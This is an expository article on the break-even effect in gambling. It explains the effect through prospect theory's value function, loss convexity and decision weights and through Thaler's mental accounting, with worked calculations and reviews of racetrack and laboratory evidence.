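# How prospect theory and mental accounting explain the break-even effect

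## The value function and the reflection effect

The break-even effect is people's tendency, after a loss, to be especially attracted to gambles that could cancel it. A card player who is 100 down at the end of an evening may accept one last coin toss that will either wipe out the loss or raise it to 200, although the same player would have refused a toss for 100 on arriving. Richard Thaler and Eric Johnson described the effect in experiments published in 1990. The usual explanation combines prospect theory and mental accounting. Prospect theory is an account of how people choose between risky options, in which each further unit lost hurts less than the one before. Mental accounting means that the player adds up the evening's results separately from other money and judges the last toss by where it would leave that total. The explanation is much weaker if losses do not hurt less and less as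 they grow.

### From final wealth to gains and losses

Before prospect theory, economists mostly analysed such choices with expected utility theory. In that theory, a person assigns a utility to each level of total wealth, multiplies the utility of each possible final wealth by its probability, and adds the results. Most applications also assume that utility rises more and more slowly with wealth. This makes the person risk averse, meaning that they prefer a sure sum to any gamble with the same expected value (the average of its outcomes, weighted by probability).

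Suppose the card player arrives with savings of 20,000. The toss on arrival is a choice between 20,000 for certain and even chances of 20,100 and 19,900. The toss at the end of the evening is a choice between 19,900 for certain and even chances of 20,000 and 19,800. A risk-averse player should refuse both, and the 100 lost in between should make almost no difference to the choice.

In *Prospect Theory*, Kahneman and Tversky (1979) moved the analysis from final wealth to changes in wealth. They drew an analogy with perception. An object at a given temperature feels hot or cold depending on the temperature the hand has adapted to, and they argued that people similarly judge money against a reference point, the level from which they count outcomes as gains or losses. The reference point is usually a person's present wealth, but expectations and the wording of a choice can shift it.

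The theory has two scales. The value function, v, gives the subjective value of each gain or loss. The decision weight, π(p), is the weight that a probability p receives in the choice. For a prospect, meaning a gamble described by its possible outcomes and their probabilities, that yields x with probability p, y with probability q and otherwise nothing, the overall value is

V = π(p)v(x) + π(q)v(y),

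with v(0) = 0, π(0) = 0 and π(1) = 1. A slightly different rule applies if the person is certain to gain something or certain to lose something. The person then takes the smaller amount, y, as given and weights only the difference: V = v(y) + π(p)[v(x) − v(y)].

Kahneman and Tversky proposed that the value function flattens as gains or losses grow. The difference between gaining 100 and gaining 200 seems larger than the difference between gaining 1,100 and gaining 1,200, and the same holds for losses. The flattening for losses is called loss convexity, and the break-even effect depends on it. The function is also steeper for losses than for gains, which is called loss aversion. Kahneman and Tversky inferred loss aversion from most people's dislike of an even chance of winning or losing the same amount, a dislike that grows with the amount.

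Decision weights are distinct from beliefs, so someone who knows that a coin is fair may still give heads a weight below one half. Kahneman and Tversky proposed that people give very small probabilities too much weight and larger ones too little. They also proposed that the weights of an event and its opposite typically add up to less than the weight of a certain outcome.

### The reflection effect

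Kahneman and Tversky gathered their evidence on paper, asking students and university faculty which of two prospects they preferred and then presenting the same pairs with every gain changed to an equal loss. The amounts were in Israeli pounds, at a time when the median family's net income was about 3,000 a month.

| Problems | Larger amount | Smaller amount | Respondents per version | Chose the larger amount as a gain | Chose the larger amount as a loss |
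|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3' | 4,000 at 80% | 3,000 for certain | 95 | 20% | 92% |
| 4 and 4' | 4,000 at 20% | 3,000 at 25% | 95 | 65% | 42% |
| 7 and 7' | 6,000 at 45% | 3,000 at 90% | 66 | 14% | 92% |
| 8 and 8' | 6,000 at 0.1% | 3,000 at 0.2% | 66 | 73% | 30% |

In Problem 3, 80% of people chose a sure gain of 3,000 over an 80% chance of gaining 4,000. In Problem 3', 92% chose an 80% chance of losing 4,000 over a sure loss of 3,000. This reversal of preference is the reflection effect. People are risk seeking when they prefer a gamble to a sure outcome equal to its expected value. In Problem 3', most people took the gamble even though its expected loss of 3,200 was larger than the sure loss.

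The pattern reverses at very small probabilities. In Problem 8 most people chose the larger, less likely gain, and in Problem 8' 70% chose the smaller, more likely loss. Kahneman and Tversky explained this with decision weights. Halving a very small probability cuts its weight by less than half, so the size of the amount affects the choice more than the difference in probability. In another problem 83% of 72 respondents accepted a sure loss of 5 to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 5,000, which is roughly what a buyer of insurance does. Later writers call the overall result the fourfold pattern: risk seeking for likely losses and unlikely gains, and risk aversion for likely gains and unlikely losses.

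Nobody in these studies won or lost anything. Kahneman and Tversky acknowledged this problem but defended the method. They argued that people often know how they would act and had no special reason to disguise it, and that laboratory gambles for real money tended to be contrived, small and repetitive.

### Separating curvature from decision weights

Problem 3' does not show that the value function is convex for losses, because the extra weight of certainty can explain the whole reversal between gains and losses even if the value function is a straight line. Suppose that it is, and that a probability of 80% gets a decision weight of 0.7. The 80% chance of gaining 4,000 is then worth 2,800, less than a sure 3,000, so people take the sure gain. The 80% chance of losing 4,000 is worth −2,800, which is better than −3,000, so they gamble on the loss.

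Kahneman and Tversky therefore used a pair of problems in which the weights drop out. In Problem 13 the choice was between a 25% chance of 6,000 and a prospect with a 25% chance of 4,000 and a 25% chance of 2,000. Of 68 respondents, 82% preferred the split version. In Problem 13' the amounts were losses, and 70% of 64 respondents preferred the single loss of 6,000. Every outcome other than zero has the same probability, so every value carries the same weight:

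π(.25)v(−6,000) > π(.25)[v(−4,000) + v(−2,000)].

Dividing by π(.25) gives v(−6,000) > v(−4,000) + v(−2,000). The pain of losing 6,000 is less than the pain of losing 4,000 plus the pain of losing 2,000, as expected if the value function flattens as losses grow.

The cancellation relies on the 1979 equation, which weights each outcome separately. In the revised theory of 1992, an outcome's weight also depends on its rank among the others, and the loss of 2,000 would normally get less weight than the loss of 4,000. That makes the split prospect less unpleasant, so a majority against it is, if anything, stronger evidence for convexity. A more serious problem is that respondents may have chosen the single loss of 6,000 because it gave them a 75% chance of losing nothing, compared with 50% for the split version. Someone who cared only about avoiding a loss would make that choice whatever the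 shape of the value function. Similarly, someone who cared only about winning something would choose with the majority in Problem 13.

In Problem 11, people imagined receiving 1,000 and then chose between a sure 500 more and an even chance of 1,000 more; 84% of 70 took the sure 500. In Problem 12, another group imagined receiving 2,000 and then chose between a sure loss of 500 and an even chance of losing 1,000; 69% of 68 gambled. In both problems, the safe option leaves a person 1,500 richer, and the gamble gives an even chance of being 1,000 or 2,000 richer, so the two are equivalent under expected utility theory. People chose differently because they ignored the bonus, taking their wealth after receiving it as the reference point. For the break-even effect to occur, people must do nearly the opposite and count an earlier loss when they make the next choice.

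### A formula for the curve

The 1979 paper has a drawing of the value function but no formula. Tversky and Kahneman supplied one in 1992:

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and v(x) = −2.25(−x)^0.88 for losses.

The exponent of 0.88 sets the curvature, and the factor of 2.25 is the degree of loss aversion. According to Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024), these are the most widely cited estimates, and they come from 25 graduate students at one elite American university.

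If decision weights equal probabilities, the formula gives a sure loss of 100 a value of −129.5. An even chance of losing 200 or nothing has half the value of a sure loss of 200, which is half of −238.3, or −119.1, so the gamble is slightly better than the sure loss of 100. An even chance of winning or losing 100 has a value of −36, so a person who can walk away at zero should refuse it. These two gambles are the card player's two tosses if the player still measures gains and losses from the start of the evening.

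The curve bends only slightly, though. In Problem 3' the same calculation gives −2,583 for the sure loss and −2,661 for the gamble, so on curvature alone people should have taken the sure loss, but only 8% did. The exponent would have to be below about 0.78 for curvature alone to favor the gamble. With the 1992 estimates, the preference for the gamble has to come from underweighting the 80% chance of loss.

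Kahneman and Tversky described the curve as only "often" convex for losses. They wrote that each further loss usually hurts less than the one before, but that this may not hold if the larger loss is intolerable. For example, a person's aversion to losses may rise sharply near the amount that would force them to sell their house and move to a worse neighbourhood. They thought such exceptions might be fairly common, because large losses often force people to change how they live.

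### Replications and the dispute over complexity

The 1979 results have held up well. In 2019, 4,098 people in 19 countries answered 17 of the original questions, again with hypothetical money, in amounts scaled to local incomes. The contrasts between Problems 3 and 3', 11 and 12, and 13 and 13' appeared in every country. Reflection was the least reliable finding. The reversal between Problems 8 and 8' appeared in 84% of the countries, and the pooled respondents showed no clear reversal between Problems 4 and 4' because they split almost evenly on both. Most effects were smaller than in 1979.

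Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, argued that much of this pattern comes from the difficulty of working out what a lottery is worth. In the main experiment, 184 people priced sets of 100 boxes, for example 90 boxes containing $25 each and 10 empty ones. In the lottery version, the person would get the contents of one box opened at random. In the other version, which Oprea calls a mirror, the person would get the average of all the boxes, here $22.50 for certain. A mirror has no risk, so any price other than the average is a mistake. People still priced mirrors much as they priced lotteries. The fourfold pattern was about 97% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and loss aversion was about 80% as strong. People whose prices deviated most from the average in one task also tended to deviate most in the other.

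Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity Comment*, reanalysed Oprea's data and blamed a confusing design. Three quarters of the participants had made errors on the comprehension questions. The rest mostly priced mirrors correctly and priced lotteries as prospect theory predicts. A post on the blog Data Colada explains how confusion could produce the same pattern. Careless answers tend towards the middle of the price scale, which is too high for a 10% chance of $25 and too low for a 90% chance. About 21% of Oprea's participants gave incoherent answers, such as a higher price for the smaller chance, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments.

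Oprea answered that the correlation between errors on mirrors and deviations on lotteries is about as strong among people who made no training errors. In a shorter response, *Reply to Data Colada*, Oprea also objected to the suggestion that the 2024 paper rejects prospect theory, which has always described what people do and left open why. The reanalysis seriously weakens the claim that people treat lotteries and mirrors alike, since those who understood the task best did not. The correlation suggests that mistakes still play some part. But no task in the experiment separates the curvature of losses from decision weights as Problem 13' does, so the dispute barely changes the evidence on loss convexity.

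Kahneman and Tversky held that the value function also describes how people feel about losses that involve no risk. In *An Experimental Comparison of Risky and Riskless Choice*, Chung, Glimcher and Tymula (2019) tested riskless choices with real incentives and found no reversal between gains and losses. The function's convexity for losses may therefore be a feature of how people gamble and a poor guide to how a loss feels.

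### Measurements of loss convexity

On average, researchers find that the value function flattens as losses grow. Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities*, combined 812 estimates of prospect theory's parameters from 166 papers. Their mean for losses corresponds to an exponent of about 0.71, which gives a stronger curve than the 1992 estimate and is enough to produce the majority choice in Problem 3' even without decision weights. *A Parametric Analysis of Prospect Theory's Functionals for the General Population* (2009) also found a convex curve for losses in a representative sample of 1,935 people, with a loss aversion of 1.6. Brown, Imai and colleagues put the mean of 607 estimates of loss aversion at 1.955, below the 2.25 of the standard formula.

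These averages combine very different results. In *Meta-Analysis of Prospect Theory Parameters*, a later version of their work, Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025) called the variation between studies "vast" and found that the best predictors of a study's result were details of how the researchers measured it. Some careful measurements show no clear convexity for losses, including one that Mohammed Abdellaoui, Frank Vossmann and Martin Weber published in 2005.

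How people are asked about a gamble can change the risk preferences they show, even when the gamble is simple. In *Prospect Theory in Choice and Pricing Tasks*, Harbaugh, Krause and Vesterlund (2001) had 96 students evaluate chances of 10%, 40% and 80% of winning or losing a real $20. The fourfold pattern appeared when the students named the most they would pay to play or avoid a gamble. When they chose between the gamble and its expected value, the pattern disappeared, and many choices went the opposite way. Someone deciding whether to take one more bet faces a choice like this, so the choice result is the bigger problem for prospect theory's explanation of the break-even effect.

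People's willingness to gamble over real losses also depends on the size of the stake. Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre (2006), in *Averting risk in the face of large losses*, paid students between €30 and €90 for their results on a quiz and called them back four months later, when they hoped the students would regard the money as their own. Thirty-four students then chose between an 80% chance of losing a given sum and a sure loss of 80% of it. The share who gambled fell from 91% at €3 to 47% at €30 and 37% at €90. Students could not face a loss larger than their quiz earnings, so the €90 figure comes from at most about nine people, all high scorers. But the decline starts well below €90, and a second group that faced a 20% chance of loss showed a similar decline, from 86% at €3 to 33% at €90.

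The 1992 formula cannot produce such a decline, because multiplying every amount in a choice by ten multiplies every value by the same factor and leaves the preferred option unchanged. Kahneman and Tversky's exception for ruinous losses does not explain the decline either, since a loss of €90 is far from ruinous. Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre cite earlier work in which the size of the stake affected choices only when the money was real, so the 1979 questionnaires may well have overstated how willing people are to gamble over large losses.

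## From an earlier loss to the next gamble

Kahneman and Tversky first derived the effect of an earlier loss in "Shifts of Reference", a short passage of their 1979 paper. It covers cases in which people measure gains and losses from something other than their current wealth. Employees feel an unexpected tax deduction from their pay as a loss because they had counted on the full amount. An entrepreneur who comes through a slump better than competitors may see a small loss as a gain. A reference point can also be out of date, so someone who has just lost money may still be measuring from what they had before the loss.

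### The example of the 2,000 loss

In Kahneman and Tversky's example, a person who has already lost 2,000 in a business venture must choose between a sure gain of 1,000 and an even chance of winning 2,000 or nothing. If the person has fully adapted to the loss, their reference point is their present position, and both options are gains. If they have not adapted at all, they see a choice between a sure loss of 1,000 and an even chance of losing 2,000 or nothing. Kahneman and Tversky expected the person who had not adapted to be more willing to gamble.

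The 1992 value function, with probabilities as decision weights, gives these values:

| Amount of the loss absorbed | Sure option, as the person sees it | Gamble, as the person sees it | Value of sure option | Value of gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1,000 | 0 or −2,000 | −982 | −904 |
| 335 | −665 | +335 or −1,665 | −686 | −686 |
| 1,000 | 0 | +1,000 or −1,000 | 0 | −273 |
| 2,000 | +1,000 | +2,000 or 0 | 437 | 402 |

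The unadapted person gambles and the fully adapted person takes the sure gain. The preference switches back to the sure gain once the person has absorbed about 335 of the 2,000, or a sixth of the loss. A win would then leave them 335 above the new reference point, and that gain is worth less than escaping a loss of the same size. With the standard formula, the prediction that the person will gamble therefore holds only if they have adapted little to the loss. It withstands more adaptation if the curve bends more. With an exponent of 0.71, the average in the meta-analysis by Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, the switch comes at about 690. Experiments are needed to show how far people actually adapt between one gamble and the next.

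Expectations can also make people more cautious. Someone who expects to buy insurance may treat the premium as money already spent. In *Reference-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, Kőszegi and Rabin describe a person who can pay $55 to insure against a 50% chance of having to pay $100. If the person expected to pay nothing, both options are losses, and loss convexity leads them to take the risk. If they expected to pay the $55, going without insurance means an even chance of gaining $55 or losing $45, and a typical degree of loss aversion is enough to make them insure.

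### The proposition and its proof

Kahneman and Tversky then stated the result in general form. Suppose a bet wins x with probability p and otherwise loses y, and a person with no earlier loss is indifferent between taking it and refusing it. After a loss of z to which the person has not adapted, they strictly prefer the bet to stopping, provided that x is greater than z, so that a win more than recovers the earlier loss.

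Because the bet is just acceptable,

π(p)v(x) + π(1−p)v(−y) = 0.

After the loss, stopping leaves the person at −z. Betting leaves them at x − z or at −y − z, so its value is

V = π(p)v(x − z) + π(1−p)v(−y − z).

The proof shows in four steps that V is greater than v(−z).

1. V > π(p)[v(x) − v(z)] + π(1−p)[v(−y) + v(−z)]. This step uses the curvature of the value function on both sides. Because the function flattens for gains, a gain of x is worth less than separate gains of x − z and z. Because it flattens for losses, a single loss of y + z hurts less than separate losses of y and z. The condition that x exceeds z makes x − z a gain.
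2. The right-hand side equals −π(p)v(z) + π(1−p)v(−z). The terms in v(x) and v(−y) add up to zero because the bet was just acceptable.
3. This is greater than [π(p) + π(1−p)]v(−z). Loss aversion makes the pain of losing z greater than the pleasure of gaining z, so −v(z) is greater than v(−z).
4. That in turn is greater than v(−z). The weights of winning and losing add up to less than one, a property that Kahneman and Tversky call subcertainty, and multiplying a negative value by a number below one brings it closer to zero.

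The conclusion still holds if decision weights equal probabilities, because the last step of the proof becomes an equality but the earlier inequalities are strict. It also holds when x equals z, so that a win exactly cancels the loss. If x is smaller than z, every outcome is a loss and the first step no longer follows.

Under the 1992 formula, a bet's attraction depends on the size of the earlier loss. If probabilities are used as weights, an even chance of winning 251 or losing 100 is just acceptable to someone starting at zero. After a loss of 100, betting has a value 52 higher than stopping. This advantage peaks at 96 after a loss of 251, which a win would exactly cancel. It falls to 67 after a loss of 1,000, so the bet remains attractive even when a win would fall well short of recovering the loss.

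This is also a good bet, with an average gain of about 75. A person starting at zero hesitates over it only because losses hurt more than gains please. The proposition explains why people who have just lost take bets they would otherwise have found borderline, and such bets may well be favourable. It does not cover the card player's fair toss for 100, which was not borderline because its value at the start of the evening was −36.

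### Loss aversion and loss convexity

Loss aversion can make a bet more acceptable after a loss even if the value function has no curvature. Suppose each unit gained adds 1 to a person's value and each unit lost subtracts 2.25. If the person starts at zero, each unit won adds 1. After a loss, each unit won adds 2.25 until the loss is recovered, and any further winnings add 1 per unit.

The table compares this straight-line function with the 1992 curve for three bets at even odds. Each figure is the value of betting minus the value of stopping, so a positive figure means the person bets.

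| Bet | Straight lines, at zero | Straight lines, 100 down | 1992 curve, at zero | 1992 curve, 100 down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win 150 or lose 100 | −37.5 | +25 | −23.6 | +26.0 |
| Win 100 or lose 100 | −62.5 | 0 | −36.0 | +10.3 |
| Win 100 or lose 110 | −73.8 | −11.3 | −41.6 | +5.1 |

If the value function consists of two straight lines, the earlier loss makes the person accept the favourable bet they would otherwise refuse. They become indifferent to the fair bet and still refuse the unfavourable one. No earlier loss, whatever its size, would make them prefer the fair bet or accept the unfavourable one. This is because the function is concave when the line is steeper below the reference point, and a person with a concave value function who weights outcomes by their probabilities never prefers a gamble to its expected value. To prefer a fair bet or accept an unfavourable one, the person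 needs a value function that is convex for losses, or distorted decision weights. With the 1992 curve, someone 100 down would risk almost 120 on a fair coin for the chance to win 100 back.

As in Problem 3', distorted probability weights can lead a player who is behind to gamble even if the value function has no curvature. If each side of a fair coin gets a weight of 0.45, a player who is 100 down values the toss at 0.45 × −450, or −202.5, and values stopping at −225, so the player takes the toss. With no earlier loss, the same player refuses it.

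Kőszegi and Rabin generalised the straight-line result. They proved that a bet that is acceptable from a fixed, riskless reference point remains acceptable when the person already faces losses, gains or other risks. They attributed people's willingness to take unfavourable risks to return to an earlier position to the way the value function flattens as losses grow, known as loss convexity. In experiments, a rise in betting after a loss is therefore evidence of loss convexity only if the bets are so unfavourable that loss aversion could not explain the rise.

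Kőszegi and Rabin also note an objection by Nicholas Barberis and Wei Xiong. People usually choose risks whose possible gains are larger than their possible losses, so they tend to end up closer to the reference point after losing than after winning. A large new bet is therefore more likely to cross the reference point after a loss than after a gain, and loss aversion can make it less attractive. With the 1992 curve, an even bet of 300 is worth 95 less than stopping to someone at zero, 37 less to someone who is 100 down, and 12 less to someone who is 300 up. A loss can therefore make a person more willing to bet than before, but still less willing than a gain would.

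### Evidence from the racetrack

As support, Kahneman and Tversky cited a 1956 study by McGlothlin, which found that people bet more on long shots as the racing day goes on. A long shot is a horse that is unlikely to win but pays many times the stake if it does. Most bettors are behind by the last race because the track keeps a share of the stakes. A long shot gives them a chance to recover the day's losses with one modest bet.

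Later data make this evidence look weak. In *Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias*, Snowberg and Wolfers (2010) note that McGlothlin's study and two well-known successors used small samples. Their own data cover 6.4 million horse starts in American races from 1992 to 2001. In American betting, winners are paid from the pooled stakes, so heavier betting on a horse lowers its payout. If losing bettors turned to long shots at the end of the day, the average return on long shots should fall in the last race. Snowberg and Wolfers found no statistically significant difference between the last race and the others.

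Even a clear shift towards long shots would not show that losing bettors caused it, since the odds combine the bets of winners and losers. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2016), in *Are Longshots Only for Losers?*, separated winners from losers in three laboratory versions of a day at the races. In each round people chose between a long shot and a favourite with a moderate chance of a small gain or loss. They chose the long shot more often in the last round, whether they had won or lost earlier and largely regardless of how much. The third experiment used money and material from a real day of racing. Xing describes a later experiment in which people who knew they were in the last round took more risk than people who did not. The approaching end of a series seems to encourage risk by itself, so McGlothlin's finding is poor evidence that bettors fail to adapt to losses.

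Records of individual bettors are more informative. Suhonen and Saastamoinen (2017), in *How Do Prior Gains and Losses Affect Subsequent Risk Taking?*, followed the online accounts of 5,217 people who bet on ten races at the Vermo track in Helsinki on one day in 2012. They measured the risk of each person's bets by variance, which rises with both the stake and the odds. Bettors took more risk when they were ahead and less when they were behind, but those who were behind still favoured bets that could bring them back to even. Suhonen explained in a university press release, *Losses reduce subsequent risk taking among bettors* (2017), that losing bettors could cut their stakes and choose odds at which one win would recover the loss.

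Such a bet counts as less risky because its variance is lower. Someone who is €40 down can break even by winning a €10 bet at 4 to 1 or a €1 bet at 40 to 1. If the odds are fair, the variance of a bet is the stake multiplied by the possible profit, which gives 400 for the €10 bet and 40 for the €1 bet. A bettor who chose the €1 bet would therefore look cautious on a measure of total risk, even though they were trying to break even.

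The curve's convexity for losses does not explain the preference for the smaller stake. If the odds are fair and outcomes are weighted by their actual probabilities, the 1992 curve slightly favours the larger €10 bet, because that bet risks more money in the range where further losses hurt less. Bettors might still prefer the long shot because they overweight small probabilities, or because the track takes less money from a smaller stake. Some losing bettors may also have had little money left in their accounts.

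The caution varied among bettors. In *Does betting experience matter in sequential risk taking in horse race wagering?* (2018), Saastamoinen and Suhonen split the same bettors by account age. When experienced bettors were behind, the variance of their bets was about 15% lower, while newer bettors showed no significant drop. In both groups, each further €10 lost was associated with a fall in variance of about 3%. The difference between the groups was only marginally significant, and account age is a crude measure of experience.

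The pattern across days is similar. In *Intelligence, conscientiousness and extraversion moderate the house money effect*, Palomäki, Laakasuo and colleagues studied a year of online betting by 11,220 Finnish men. Daily stakes averaged about €72 after a winning day and €48 after a losing day. The men also returned sooner after winning, in about 6 days on average compared with 18. In an earlier conference abstract, *Playing it safe with the house money* (2023), Palomäki reported no break-even effect from one betting day to the next. These results count against a general rise in risk taking after losses, but daily stakes cannot show whether a bettor chose odds that would recover the previous day's loss.

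### Stating choices as final assets

Kahneman and Tversky suggested that people could avoid risk seeking over losses by thinking of each option as the total wealth it would leave them with. If the person in their example has 50,000 left after losing 2,000, the choice is between ending with 51,000 for certain and an even chance of ending with 50,000 or 52,000. The reference point is then zero wealth, so every outcome is a gain. The value function is probably concave for all gains, which makes the sure option look better. In *Losses reduce subsequent risk taking among bettors*, Suhonen and Saastamoinen give related advice to investors whose stock has plunged. They suggest asking whether you would buy the stock today and considering selling if not. This moves the reference point to what the investor has now rather than to zero wealth.

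Kahneman and Tversky called describing outcomes as final assets "perhaps the most effective procedure" for eliminating risk seeking over losses, but they argued for it from the theory and did not test it. People seldom think in terms of final assets unprompted, as the answers to Problems 11 and 12 showed. Kahneman and Tversky made an exception for gambles with a low probability of winning. A change of reference point does not stop people from giving small probabilities too much weight, so a bettor who thinks only about total wealth may still back a long shot in the last race.

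## Mental accounts and the choice to keep gambling

Kahneman and Tversky's proposition concerns a person who still counts an earlier loss, but prospect theory has no rule for which losses people keep counting. A bettor who is $140 down on the day may also be $900 down on the year, and may have paid a $60 parking fine that morning. A $140 win is a pure gain if the bettor counts none of these losses, a full recovery if only the day's betting counts, and a small part of the loss if the whole year counts. Schneider, Kauffman and Ranieri (2016), in *The effects of surrounding positive and negative experiences on risk taking*, note that the theory also leaves open how and when people reset the reference point. Richard Thaler's work on mental accounting, mainly in papers from 1985 and 1999, fills part of this gap.

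### The day's account at the racetrack

Thaler proposed that people sort money into mental accounts by source or purpose and judge each account's total separately. A racegoer opens an account with the first bet, updates the balance after each race and closes the account when they go home. An investor opens one by buying a stock and closes it by selling. Until the sale, a fall in the price may not feel final, because it could still recover.

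In a 1981 paper on framing, Tversky and Kahneman described a person who has lost $140 at the track and is considering a $10 bet on a 15-to-1 long shot in the last race. The researchers counted a win as a gain of $140, which would exactly cancel the day's loss. The bet is fair if the horse has a 1 in 15 chance of winning.

If the bettor judges the last race alone, the choice is between nothing and a bet that wins $140 or loses $10. If the bettor judges the whole day, the choice is between a sure loss of $140 and a bet that ends the day at zero or at −$150. The table gives the values under the 1992 value function, weighted first by probabilities and then by the decision weights that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992. The textbook chapter *The Reality of Homo sapiens* gives the formula for these decision weights.

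| What the bettor judges | Weights | Value of not betting | Value of betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last race alone | Probabilities | 0 | −10.8 |
| Last race alone | 1992 decision weights | 0 | −2.2 |
| Whole day | Probabilities | −174.1 | −172.7 |
| Whole day | 1992 decision weights | −174.1 | −152.1 |

The bettor refuses the bet when judging the race alone but accepts it when judging the whole day. If probabilities are used as weights, though, accepting is only slightly better than refusing, at −76.7 against −77.4 before multiplying by 2.25 for loss aversion. With curvature alone, the bettor would accept the bet until the chance of winning fell to about 1 in 17, when the bet would lose about 12% of the stake on average. Most of the long shot's appeal in the last two rows comes from the extra weight the bettor gives to a small chance of winning. The mental account matters because it makes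 that small chance a chance of ending the day without a loss.

### Hedonic editing

The racetrack example takes the day's account as given. Thaler also asked how people combine outcomes when they have some freedom to choose, and proposed the hedonic editing hypothesis, that they do it in whichever way feels best. Given the shape of the value function, this hypothesis yields four rules. The values in the table again use the 1992 formula.

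| Outcomes | Value if segregated | Value if integrated | Better choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains of 20 and 25 | 31.0 | 28.5 | Segregate | Each gain starts on the steep part of the curve for gains |
| Losses of 50 and 20 | −101.8 | −94.6 | Integrate | The second loss falls where further losses hurt less |
| Gain of 100, loss of 70 | −37.1 | 19.9 | Integrate | The gain absorbs the loss, so loss aversion never applies |
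| Loss of 5,000, gain of 10 | −4,040.7 | −4,041.2 | Segregate | A small gain adds more at zero than far down the loss curve |

Thaler called the small gain in the last row a silver lining. Under the 1992 formula, setting the gain against the loss feels better than segregating it unless the gain is less than about one three-hundredth of the loss.

Thaler and Johnson tested the hypothesis by asking people whether they would rather have two events happen on the same day or some time apart. *The Reality of Homo sapiens* describes the support they found as unconvincing. People wanted to spread out gains, as the hypothesis predicts, but they also wanted to spread out losses, although integrating them should hurt less. Apparently a first loss made them more sensitive to another one. This is hard to reconcile with the standard account of the break-even effect, in which a person who has already lost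 money hardly minds losing more.

### Thaler and Johnson's gambles

Thaler and Johnson's 1990 paper, *Gambling with the House Money and Trying to Break Even*, also reports experiments in which people chose whether to gamble for real money after a gain or a loss. Thaler's 1999 review of mental accounting gives the results for three of these choices, made by MBA students. The last two columns of the table show how much better or worse gambling is than the safe option under the 1992 formula, with probabilities as weights.

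| Earlier result | Gamble | Safe option | Share who gambled | Advantage of gambling, earlier result ignored | Advantage of gambling, earlier result integrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Won $30 | Even chance of winning or losing $9 | No change | 70% | −4.3 | −0.1 |
| Lost $30 | Even chance of winning or losing $9 | No change | 40% | −4.3 | +0.2 |
| Lost $30 | One-in-three chance of winning $30 | $10 for certain | 60% | −0.9 | +1.5 |

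After the $30 loss, most students refused the $9 coin flip but accepted the chance to win back the whole $30. Most should have refused both gambles if they had ignored the earlier loss, and accepted both if they had fully integrated it. Full integration favors the coin flip only slightly, however, because the choice is between an even chance of being $21 or $39 down and a sure $30 down, and the value curve hardly bends over such a short range. Using the 1992 decision weights raises the advantage of gambling to about 1.3 for the coin flip and 6.1 for the chance to break even, so full integration still predicts gambling in both cases.

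Thaler and Johnson proposed a different rule, quasi-hedonic editing. After a loss, people evaluate further outcomes separately from it, so loss aversion makes the coin flip unattractive. But if a gamble could cancel the earlier loss completely, people combine the two. They compare a one-in-three chance of breaking even with the certainty of ending $20 behind, and they choose the gamble.

The rule also applies to the students who had just won $30, 70% of whom accepted the coin flip. Thaler and Johnson called this greater willingness to gamble after a gain the house money effect, because gamblers tend to treat winnings as the casino's money. Under the rule, people subtract a new loss from their winnings but count a new gain separately. This makes the value of the coin flip 0.8 higher than that of stopping. If people either ignored the $30 or integrated it fully, the flip would be unattractive.

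Quasi-hedonic editing fits all three majorities, but it describes the break-even effect more than it explains it. Hedonic editing derives its rules from one principle, that people choose the grouping that feels best, but under that principle people would also integrate the $9 outcomes with the $30 loss. Thaler and Johnson's rule makes full recovery a special case to match people's choices. It doesn't explain why people would judge a gamble that could win back $29 of a $30 loss so differently from one that could win back all of it. Prospect theory does explain why people take the gamble once they integrate it with the loss.

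The comparison between the two gambles after a loss also has a weakness. Unlike the chance to win $30, the coin flip could leave a student further behind, so students who wanted to avoid losing any more would have had that reason to refuse only the flip. A cleaner test would keep the gamble the same and change the size of the earlier loss, so that a win would fully recover it in only one case.

Schneider and colleagues found that people took more risk after losses even when no single gamble could recover them. In their first experiment, 82 students chose between pairs of hypothetical 50/50 gambles. One group faced 18 extra pairs containing only losses, which would have left its members about $2,500 down on average. No gamble in the test set could win more than about $150, yet this group took more risk on those gambles and continued to do so after the all-loss pairs stopped. A group that faced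 extra pairs containing only gains took less risk, the opposite of the house money effect. The money was imaginary, but the results fit full integration better than quasi-hedonic editing. *Windfall Gains and House Money*, which distinguishes winnings from money that people simply receive, also found that the house money effect is far less general than the effect of a windfall.

### Paper losses and realized losses

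Studies disagree on whether people take more or less risk after a loss. Imas (2016) argued in *The Realization Effect* that this depends on whether the loss has been realized, meaning settled by a transfer of money. A paper loss stays in an open mental account, so people combine it with the next gamble and take more risk to recover it. Realizing the loss closes the account, so people evaluate the next gamble from zero and are more cautious.

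Merkle, Müller-Dethard and Weber (2020), in *Closing a mental account*, repeated Imas's main experiment with 203 people. Each person received an envelope containing €8 and could stake up to €2 in each of four rounds. The experimenter rolled a die, and participants received seven times their stake if their assigned number came up and lost the stake if it didn't. After the third round, half the participants settled up in cash, with losers handing back money from the envelope. The others only saw their results on a screen. The table shows how the average stake changed between the third and fourth rounds, in cents.

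| Experiment | Change after a paper result | Change after a realized result | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imas, after losses | +23 | −15 | 38 |
| Merkle and colleagues, after losses | +4 | −12 | 16 |
| Merkle and colleagues, after gains | +13 | −9 | 22 |

The gap of 16 cents after losses was not statistically significant (p = 0.12), even with 115 people in the comparison, about twice as many as in Imas's. Its 95% confidence interval ran from −4 to 34 cents, which narrowly excluded the original gap of 38 cents. The change of only 4 cents after a paper loss is a larger problem for the break-even effect. People became somewhat more cautious after paying for their losses, but those with a paper loss did not chase it. The gap after gains was significant, as was the combined gap across all participants.

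Merkle and colleagues suggest that people with a paper loss did not need to raise their stakes to break even. Those in the paper group who lost all three rounds were down €2.67 on average. A win brought a profit of six times the stake, so they could break even with a stake of €0.45, which was less than the €0.78 they had staked in the third round.

Realizing the loss did not fully restore people's original attitude to risk. Those who had paid their losses staked €0.68 in the fourth round, compared with €0.90 in the first. If closing the account had erased the loss, the two figures should have been about the same. The lower stake fits better with the idea that a loss makes people more sensitive to further losses.

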